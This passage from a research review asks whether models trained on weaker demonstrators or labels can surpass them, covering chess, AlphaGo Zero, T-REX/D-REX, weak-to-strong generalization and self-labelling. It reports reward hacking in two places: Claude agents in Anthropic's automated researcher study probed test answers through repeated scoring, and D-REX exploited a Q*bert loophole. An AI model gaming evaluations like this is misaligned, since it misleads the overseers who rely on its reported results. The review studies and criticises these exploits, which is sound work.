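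They measured diversity by normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move in a position and 1 if every legal move is equally common. They calculated it for roughly 3,000 common positions in each set of games. Average entropy fell when the limit rose from 1000 to 1300, and fell again at 1500, as their explanation predicts.

This is suggestive, but there were only three sets of games, and the players' skill changed along with their diversity. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique and so has only one recorded move. In the openings, players may choose different moves because their tastes differ, which doesn't make voting more effective. None of the three models got much beyond 1500, and a simpler explanation may be that this is about as well as a network of this size can play from move text alone. Training the same network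 on games by much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues directly varied how much the experts differed. Five artificial experts sorted random data into ten classes, each using its own distorted copy of the correct rule. A simple model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Larger distortions also make the experts less accurate, however, which makes the best one easier to beat.

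The team also tested language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the answers of models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters. This shows that removing noise helps in language as well as in chess, but the test did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from.

### Experts in a fictional world

In the chess data, skill, style and variety all change together. Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could change one condition at a time. It had about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts such as where someone died or who governs a town. Because the names were invented, a language model could not have learned the facts in pretraining. Simulated experts, each with its own mix of true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these entities. The team then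 fine-tuned a model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete each fact.

The first experiment tested voting. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief in place of each of the others. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The number of experts mattered because each one repeated the same false beliefs throughout. With only a few experts, the same errors recur often in the training data, and training does little to favor the correct answers over them.

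The result also depends on how the simulation produced errors. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts are right, and the other 80 hold false beliefs that the program drew separately for each expert. Those beliefs are scattered over many possible answers, so 20 votes are usually enough to win. If 30 of the 80 had shared a mistake, perhaps from a common source, their answer would have won. The experiment shows that a model can extract the truth from very poor demonstrators when their errors are independent, but it doesn't show how often real experts' errors are independent.

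The second experiment tested selection, the remedy that Abreu and colleagues propose for shared misconceptions. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a different pattern of knowledge across them, covering either 1% or 10% of all the facts. An expert who was right about a share $s$ of an area wrote down any given fact in that area with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

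The setting $\alpha$ controls how closely experts keep to what they know. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert who knows nothing about an area never writes about it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, that expert records a fifth of the facts that come up, while an expert who knows the area perfectly records all of them.

Accuracy rose as the team increased $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1, and with enough experts it came close to 100%, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. This supports the idea that a model can outperform all its sources if people write mainly about subjects they understand. The result is weaker evidence about shared misconceptions, because the program again drew each expert's false beliefs separately. A harder test would have given the non-experts the same false beliefs and checked whether the specialists' answers still prevailed.

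The third experiment tested whether a model could answer questions that no expert could. Each expert now knew one area and made no errors. Each test question required two facts from different areas, such as where a character died and who governs that place. The team used a larger model, with a billion parameters, and also trained it on 80,000 two-step examples in which a single expert knew both facts.

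| Method | Accuracy on two-step questions across areas |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Standard training with more varied wording of the single facts | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step before answering | over 60% |

The model could complete nearly all the single facts, so it usually knew both facts and still failed to combine them. Adding more two-step examples helped steadily, but they could only come from pairs of facts within one expert's area, which limited the supply. Preliminary tests suggested that a larger model would help little.

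Writing out the intermediate step made the biggest difference. The model could then answer two simple questions in turn, each of which some expert knew the answer to. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into selecting the right expert's knowledge. A developer who wants a model to combine different people's knowledge should probably let it reason in steps.

### Go with and without human teachers

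Earlier research on games and robots mostly assumed the imitation ceiling existed and looked for ways around it. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. They warned that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it.

For comparison, a second network of the same design was trained to predict human experts' moves from a large set of their games. It played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training, even though the second network remained better at predicting professionals' moves. Accuracy at predicting experts is therefore a poor guide to playing strength, because experts would not have chosen many of the best moves.

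The comparison shows that self-play was the better training method, but not whether the imitator had surpassed the people it imitated, because the imitator played against another program and the comparison did not account for the human players' strength.

AlphaGo Zero also learned partly by imitation. In each position, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually found stronger moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then used the same cross-entropy loss as supervised fine-tuning to make the network more likely to choose the moves the search favoured. Because the demonstrator was the network combined with search, it improved whenever the network did and could keep ahead of it in a way that a fixed group of human demonstrators cannot.

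A program that learns partly from human games can still surpass human players when its training also includes self-play. AlphaGo Master, which had the same basic design as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human data, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. A later version of AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, so human data may have made AlphaGo Master weaker than it could have been.

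### Working out what a poor demonstrator was trying to do

Self-play needs a score to learn from, and many tasks have none. An alternative is to infer the goal from the demonstrations and then train the model to pursue it. A person who plays a video game badly may still reveal the goal of the game, particularly if someone can rank the attempts.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method of this kind called T-REX. It starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network learns to assign a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each moment $s$ of play, so that better demonstrations receive higher totals. If $\hat J_i$ and $\hat J_j$ are the totals for two demonstrations, the network's predicted probability that $j$ is the better one is

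$$\frac{e^{\hat J_j}}{e^{\hat J_i}+e^{\hat J_j}}$$

If two demonstrations have total rewards of 1 and 2, for instance, the second has a predicted 73% chance of being better. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the ranking. A second model then learns by trial and error to maximize the inferred reward.

Brown and colleagues used demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs. Their method, T-REX, which infers a reward from the demonstrations, surpassed the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. A method that copied the demonstrations did worse than their average in all eight games. T-REX scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. This was probably because the inferred reward was wrong for situations that the demonstrations had not reached.

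The results with people were mixed. When T-REX learned from games played by human novices and ranked by true score, it beat the best novice in three of five games. In another test, online workers watched pairs of videos from the program-made demonstrations and chose the better performance. Their combined judgements were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Even with these imperfect judgements, T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

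*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for people to rank demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, first trains a model to copy the demonstrations, then makes it act at random some of the time. More random actions usually mean worse performance, so D-REX ranks the model's attempts by how much randomness was added. The rest of the procedure follows T-REX. D-REX surpassed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although these figures come from the best of three training runs. In the racing game Enduro, the demonstrations averaged 86 points, the copying model 83 and D-REX 248.

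One of the eight successes, in the game Q*bert, came from exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. D-REX scored more than 22,000 points, compared with 850 for the best demonstration. The score counts as superhuman, but the behaviour is probably not what a demonstrator would have wanted. Without an official score, it might be difficult to distinguish this kind of exploit from real skill.

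T-REX and D-REX are consistent with the claim that pure imitation has a ceiling, because both add information about which behaviour is better and let the model practise. D-REX assumes that adding noise makes performance steadily worse. A follow-up, *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), instead estimated from the data how performance changes with noise, and its method outperformed D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three simulated robotics tasks.

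Other researchers have tried to work out which demonstrators to trust. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), each simulated demonstrator was skilled in a different small puzzle world and performed poorly in the others. A model that estimated their skills while imitating them performed adequately in two of the worlds. In the third, which required unlocking two doors, the model opened only the first.

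Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested much worse demonstrations, from six simulated demonstrators who chose well only 5% to 15% of the time. Their method first trains a network to guess which demonstrator produced each action. If one demonstrator acts well 15% of the time and another 5%, good actions are three times as likely to come from the first, so knowing an action's likely source helps predict its quality. The network can confuse good with bad, but an expert can correct this by checking a handful of actions. The model then practises, with the estimated quality of its actions as the reward.

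In a task where a simulated four-legged robot learns to run, the demonstrations averaged 1,816 points. Plain imitation scored 1,473 and the new method scored 5,932, slightly more than the 5,542 scored by a standard method that learned from the good actions alone. However, the good actions came from a fully trained program, so the data already contained excellent behaviour and the method only had to identify it. All six demonstrators also mixed the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour in different proportions. Data from human demonstrators who fail in different ways, or who all lack the same skill, would not distinguish good behaviour from bad so clearly.

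## Experiments with a weaker model as the teacher

Theory suggests that a capable student can improve on its teacher when pretraining has already given it most of what it needs. Researchers usually test this with a small language model in place of the less skilled person and a large one as the model being trained. These experiments are cheap, and researchers can make the gap in ability as wide as they like.

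Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for this work in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They split a set of questions in half and fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on the correct answers to the first half. The teacher then labelled the second half, making some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with proper supervision.

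The three scores give the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{correctly supervised student} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the correctly supervised student 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the correctly supervised student has a PGR of 1. If the imitation ceiling held, the PGR would never be above 0.

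### Half the gap on language tasks, a tenth on preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. They tested 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. The student outperformed its teacher in nearly every pairing. When a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers, although the median was closer to a quarter with the smallest teacher.

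The results in chess were more mixed. The models had to find the best move in puzzles from Lichess. The PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers, and some students did worse than they had before training on the weak labels. Training in stages helped, with the smallest model teaching a somewhat larger one, which then taught the next.

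The third task was reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the least encouraging result and probably the most relevant, because the task is closest to how developers use human judgement. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models don't represent this kind of comparison prominently. Consistent with this, the PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any ratings.

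### Copying mistakes, and a way to resist them

The students also picked up some of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions and the student gives the same answer on 85, at most 70 of those shared answers can be correct, so the student has copied at least 15 of the teacher's 30 mistakes.

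When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. But the researchers could only identify that moment by checking against the correct answers, which a developer with only weak supervision wouldn't have.

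Their remedy, the auxiliary confidence loss, partly trains the student on its own answers. For each yes/no question $x$, the student gives a probability $f(x)$ that the answer is yes. The method rounds this to 1 or 0, using a cutoff that makes half the answers in each batch a yes. It then mixes the rounded answer $\hat f(x)$ with the teacher's probability $f_w(x)$ to get a new training target:

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

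The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and grows over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students, so the teacher's labels count more early on and the student's own answers count more later.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3, but the mixed target keeps it close to 0.9.

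With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is risky, however, because it reinforces the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and because the cutoff depends on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be yes.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried the confidence loss on openly available models, with GPT-2 teaching a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the confidence loss raised the PGR from 46% to 61% on science questions and from 21% to 27% on commonsense questions about short texts. On yes/no questions about passages, it lowered the PGR from 4% to −11%, meaning the student did worse than its teacher.

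Lang and colleagues' own method trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When it confidently predicts that it can, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This method did better on all three tasks, with PGRs of 65%, 35% and 15%, but training the student to make these predictions required other questions with known answers.

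### Claude agents look for better methods

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did the research. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The task was again to predict which of two chat responses was better. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including unsupervised elicitation, which needs no labels from a teacher, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

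One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and relabels the data accordingly. It first has the untrained student compare each pair of responses several times, with different wording and with the responses in both orders. The average answer gives a first estimate of which response is better, and the variation between answers shows how stable that estimate is.

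The method then estimates how often the teacher makes mistakes on different kinds of example. It has no correct answers to check against, so it looks for the pattern of errors that makes the teacher's labels most probable, given the teacher's confidence and the student's answers. Dawid and Skene used the same general idea in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers.

Bayes' rule combines the two estimates. Suppose the student's answers give response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. Suppose also that, on examples like this one, the teacher chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then

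$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.70$$

so the new label favours A, against the teacher. If the teacher were much more reliable on such examples, choosing B 95% of the time when B is better and only 5% when A is, the probability for A would fall to about 17% and the teacher's choice would stand. The student trains on these probabilities, its improved answers lead to a better estimate of the teacher's errors, and the method repeats the cycle once more.

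The headline figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well on the test questions. Some trained models from many random starting points and used the one that scored best to train the next. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the exploits it detected, but repeated scoring can inflate a result even without deliberate exploits.

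The methods' results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on checking computer code. The code figure was still about twice that of the human researchers' methods. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, because it relied heavily on the untrained student's answers, which were much weaker there.

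Wen and colleagues also tried the relabelling method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the responses were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked in the wrong way, since they made the model answer with a single letter and no reasoning. That may be right, but nobody has yet shown that the near-complete recovery extends beyond small models.

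### Choosing which labels to trust

Besides relabelling, another way to handle an unreliable teacher is to keep only the labels that are probably right. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to read the teacher's internal activity as it finishes an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers. It then scores the teacher's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

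The table gives results for a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion. Each kind of training used the same number of examples. The teacher scored 52.6% on the knowledge questions and 6.9% on the chess puzzles.

| What the student trained on | Knowledge questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.4% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen teacher labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Most trusted teacher labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
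| Correct labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

On the knowledge questions, a teacher that was right about half the time brought the student most of the way to the score it reached with correct labels, even without the filter. But the student already had most of its ability before this training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues account for this by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 87% for random labels and 101% for trusted ones. The standard PGR starts from the teacher's score instead, so the student would have a PGR of 0.78 before any training. A high PGR therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the weak labels taught the student much.

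The chess result is more surprising, because the student did better with the teacher's labels than with the official answers. About 95% of the trusted labels matched the official move. Using Stockfish, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that some of the others were good moves that the answer key had counted as wrong. These moves explain little of the gain, though, because the student still scored 43.6% when trained on the same puzzles with the official answers. The choice of puzzles therefore mattered more than the labels. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but a random selection of equally easy ones didn't help the largest student. It is not entirely clear why the filter's selection worked so well.

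The advantage also depended on the models. When the teacher and student came from another model family, OLMo 2, the filter raised the largest student's chess score from 38.3% to 41.5%, well below the 54.5% that student reached with correct labels. The network also became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer would therefore need known answers to fairly similar questions, which may not exist in the domains where people are least reliable.

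### Many cheap labels or fewer good ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap labels or fewer accurate ones, a trade-off that Mallen and Belrose studied in 2024. If errors are random, a label that is right with probability $p$ is worth roughly $(2p-1)^2$ perfect labels for estimating how strongly a feature predicts a yes/no answer. A thousand labels that are 70% accurate are therefore worth about 160 perfect ones. If a perfect label costs ten times as much, the same money buys only 100, so the cheap labels are the better purchase. At 60% accuracy, a thousand cheap labels are worth only about 40 perfect ones, and the perfect labels are the better purchase.

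The calculation doesn't hold for systematic errors, and it ignores which questions receive accurate labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a teacher answer each mathematics problem ten times and kept a problem only if enough of the answers agreed. A stricter filter made the remaining labels more accurate but removed more of the hard problems. Average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of problems about counting and probability fell from 11% to 4%. As the filter became stricter, the student's score improved at first and then declined.

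Shi and colleagues recovered some of the discarded problems. They trained the student on the teacher's most consistent answers, had this improved student answer the discarded problems, and kept its consistent answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the student on both sets of answers. On a test of school mathematics, a student from Meta's Llama 3 family scored 75.2% when trained on unfiltered answers, 80.3% after the first stage and 81.5% after the second.

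Measured by PGR, the same improvement is from 7% to 121%. The jump looks so large because the teacher and the correctly supervised student were only five or six percentage points apart in accuracy, so the accuracy figures are a better guide to what changed.

Burns and colleagues had earlier found that training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but no longer helped at 70% to 80%. They also trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles alone. The models' overall test scores improved, but their scores on puzzles rated above 2000 stayed the same or fell slightly. Accurate labels on easy cases may therefore not be enough to improve a model on hard ones.

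One method that Anthropic's agents found uses the doubtful labels instead of discarding them. It trains the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. Its PGR was 0.68.

### Learning to reason from a weaker model

A demonstration shows the student how to reach a judgement, while a label gives only the judgement itself. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned students on weaker models' full written solutions to mathematics problems. In their main example, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 59.0% on the MATH test, while the student had 7 billion and scored 60.2% before this fine-tuning. The teacher had already learned to write long step-by-step solutions through reinforcement learning.

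| Training for the student | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Teacher's solutions with wrong final answers | 70.2% |
| All the teacher's solutions | 71.2% |
| Teacher's solutions with correct final answers | 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the student itself | 80.2% |

The student surpassed its teacher by 20 points, although it had learned only by imitating the teacher's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning would have put it 21.2 points above the teacher, so imitation achieved about 94% of that margin with far less computing. When the student imitated all the teacher's solutions, correct or not, the share was 58%.

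Training on wrong solutions helped the student almost as much as training on the unfiltered set, probably because a solution with a wrong step can still show how to set out and work through a problem. The form of the demonstrations seems to have mattered more than the teacher's overall ability. A teacher with 32 billion parameters and no training in step-by-step reasoning was more accurate than the small teacher on a harder competition test, but a student that imitated it reached only 67.2% on MATH. These results suggest that the demonstrations mostly elicited an ability the student already had.

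If the teacher was too weak, training on all its solutions made the student worse. A teacher with half a billion parameters, which scored 32.2%, lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. Training on only that teacher's correct solutions instead raised the score to 69.2%.

These results are strong evidence against a general imitation ceiling, but the method relied on more than weak demonstrations. The teacher had learned to reason by training on problems with known answers, and selecting its correct solutions also required known answers. A closer human equivalent would be a mediocre mathematician who works methodically and whose final answers someone else can check.

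### Criticism instead of demonstrations

Someone who can't solve a problem may still notice a gap in another person's solution. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with models in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. The stronger model answers a question, the weaker one criticises the answer, and the stronger one revises it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weaker model scored 40.0% alone. The stronger model scored 71.7% alone and 75.0% with the weaker model's criticism, a difference of only two problems. With another pair of models, the stronger model's score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

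Some of this gain may come from the second attempt rather than the criticism. Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With these harmful critiques, the stronger model followed the instructions at least once in 16 tries on 88% of tasks, compared with 78% without critiques and 91% with ordinary ones. On difficult science questions, however, the harmful critiques removed the benefit entirely. A comparison in which the model revised its answer without a critique would have helped separate the two effects.

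The same team then trained the stronger model to work without the critic. For each answer, they trained the model's next-token probabilities without the critique to match its probabilities with the critique. On the instruction test, the average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the best round of training but fell to 39.3% by the last.

Criticizing answers is still a promising role for less skilled people, because it is less demanding than writing a full answer. But Jin and colleagues trained only on critiques that had led to a correct revision, so their method, too, required knowing the correct answers.

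### When weak supervision fails

The student in Yuan and colleagues' main example came from a family of models pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, show how much this can matter. They weakened the rewards in reinforcement learning by using very few problems, giving the grading program wrong answers, or replacing the correct answers with signals from the model itself, such as its most common answer.

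With only eight training problems, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics improved steadily for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard test. A Llama model was getting nearly all the available rewards after 55 steps but gained only 10.8 points. Part of the difference may be that the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions and so had less to gain. But when half or more of the training answers were wrong, the Llama model's performance on new problems fell while its training rewards hardly changed, apparently because it was memorizing the wrong answers. Wrong answers also hurt a Qwen model's performance on puzzles about graphs, a subject that is rare in pretraining data.

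Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would predict failure before training began. They found that whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answer predicted failure, but the variety of its answers didn't. Models that reached correct answers through steps that didn't justify them tended to memorize.

The researchers got a basic Llama model to learn under all three kinds of weak reward by first pretraining it further on mathematics and fine-tuning it on demonstrations of worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, failed. So demonstrations can help a model learn from poor feedback later, even if imitation alone would not improve it much.

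### How a small model differs from a person

A small model and a person may score the same and still make different mistakes, and the kind of mistake strongly affects what the student learns. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues compared two equally accurate sets of labels. The student became much more accurate than the labels when their errors were random, but improved very little when it could reproduce the errors exactly.

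Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, which suggests that a small model's errors are hard for a large model to reproduce. People's errors may be easier to copy, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing to predict what people will say, including their mistakes. If so, experiments with small teachers underestimate how often models will copy people's errors.

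The researchers tested an extreme version of this worry by stating the teacher's opinion of the answer in every question. The student could then imitate the teacher perfectly by repeating that opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Real annotators' opinions don't appear in the question, but a model that could predict them well enough would be in much the same position.

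The students' pretraining text may also have included similar questions with answers. Future models might have abilities that no one has written about, and these could be harder to bring out. One experiment with images is somewhat reassuring. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. The newer models still recovered 42% to 58% of the gap.

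The most pervasive difference between these experiments and training on demonstrations from less skilled people is that the researchers had correct answers. Burns and colleagues trained their teachers on them, and later methods used them to filter solutions and critiques or to learn which labels to trust. Some methods, such as the confidence loss, need no correct answers during training, but the researchers who developed them could still use correct answers to check which versions worked. Where people are the best available judges, nobody can make those checks with confidence. Burns and colleagues suggested a test closer to that situation, in which people label questions outside their own expertise and researchers train a strong model on the labels.

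## Training on human labels compared with better labels or none

Experiments that use small models as teachers don't show how a model responds to the mistakes people make. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) compared verified labels, labels from people, and labels that a pretrained model had produced for itself. If a model does better with its own labels than with people's, the human labels were probably limiting its performance.

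### How a model can label its own training data

The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a set of claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", and looks for a true or false label for each. The labels should predict one another, so that a model shown all the other claims with their labels could easily guess any one label. They also shouldn't contradict one another. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be labeled correct.

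The score for a set of labelled claims $D$ combines the two requirements:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to label $y_i$ for claim $x_i$ given the rest of the set, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ is a weight, initially 50.

For example, the claims to be labelled might be that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same pair for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The ban on contradictions leaves four possible labellings of these four claims. The labels are easiest for the model to predict when honesty and correct code are both labelled as more harmless, because that fits a concept the model already has. Without the ban, the search could get a high score by giving every claim the same label,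 and on one dataset it almost always did.

Two thousand claims have $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, so the search can only approximate the best one. It begins with a few random labels, typically eight, and then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a claim, favouring unlabelled claims with a logical connection to labelled ones.
2. It gives the claim the label that the model finds most probable.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the permitted combination with the highest score.
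4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $\delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and declines.

The search keeps 82% of changes that lower the score by 2 when $T$ is 10, but only 14% when $T$ is 1. Keeping some of these changes lets it recover from bad early labels. Even when the starting labels were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, the model trains on the final labels or reads them as examples in its prompt.

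### Verified, crowdsourced and random labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and pairs of chat responses. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Source of the training labels | Mathematics | Misconceptions | Chat responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answers | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
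| Crowdsourced annotators | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o, a commercial chat model | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| The model itself, using ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

Training on the model's own labels scored within about a point of training on verified labels and 2.5 points above training on crowdsourced ones. For the chat responses, each training label came from one annotator, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. The model trained without human labels therefore agreed with a group of people slightly better than the model trained on individuals' labels did.

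Wen and colleagues also made random changes to the model's labels while keeping their accuracy the same. The changed labels worked much worse, even though random errors are usually easier to overcome. A likely explanation is that the model would have made its own errors anyway, whereas random errors contradict things it already gets right.

A later re-test makes these results less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, put examples with random labels in the model's prompt. Depending on the dataset, this alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. On the chat responses, a single example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. The examples helped mostly by showing the task and the format of the answer. If random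 labels do nearly as well as correct ones, a small advantage over crowdsourced labels is weak evidence about the quality of human judgement.

The near-tie with verified labels also depended on the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points. Their simpler self-labelling methods gained less or nothing, and some fell almost to chance. They didn't test ICM at this scale. They suggest that large training runs teach a model something new, while small ones mostly elicit what it already knows.

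They also found that the ban on contradictions in the misconceptions test relied on the answer key, because it required answers with the same true value to receive the same label. A model that recognized one wrong answer could therefore get several others right automatically, so 90.9% is probably too high. They had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code, too. On the chat responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples.

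### Guessing which blog post a man wrote

The most direct test of weak human supervision uses a task that models do much better than people. Wen and colleagues paired blog posts by men with blog posts by women, according to the bloggers' own profiles, and the task was to pick the one written by the man. They chose it to study an ability that pretraining had already produced, not to get better at guessing bloggers' gender.

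Five hired annotators, all native English speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, labelled 48 training examples for the model's prompt and 100 test examples to estimate human accuracy. They were right on 60% of the test examples and 53.8% of the training examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model scored 80.5% with correct labels in its prompt and 79.7% with its own labels. It did significantly worse with the annotators' labels, so in this case human labels reduced the performance of a model that could outperform the annotators.

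With so few examples, 53.8% accuracy can't be distinguished from guessing. If the errors were random, a label of that accuracy would be worth about 0.6% of a correct one, by the $(2p-1)^2$ rule, so 48 such labels would be worth less than one correct label. The test therefore shows that almost worthless labels are a poor guide, but not what would happen with people who were right 70% of the time, or with thousands of their labels. The model also only read the labels in its prompt, and fine-tuning might have given a different result.

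Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model scored about 75% with no labels at all, compared with 78% with correct ones. Wen and colleagues had measured about 65% without labels, and differences in prompt wording may explain part of the gap. Random labels lowered the model's accuracy significantly. The annotators' labels may therefore have made the model less accurate, by leading it to infer a different task from the one it could already do.

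### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues then tried ICM on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 5,000 pairs of responses and a one-sentence description of the task, judging which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. The pretrained model labelled the pairs with a faster version of ICM. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and, for comparison, another on high-quality human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 attempts at mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks.

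The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were especially good. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they measure what Anthropic's training process rewards, not how useful people found the assistants.

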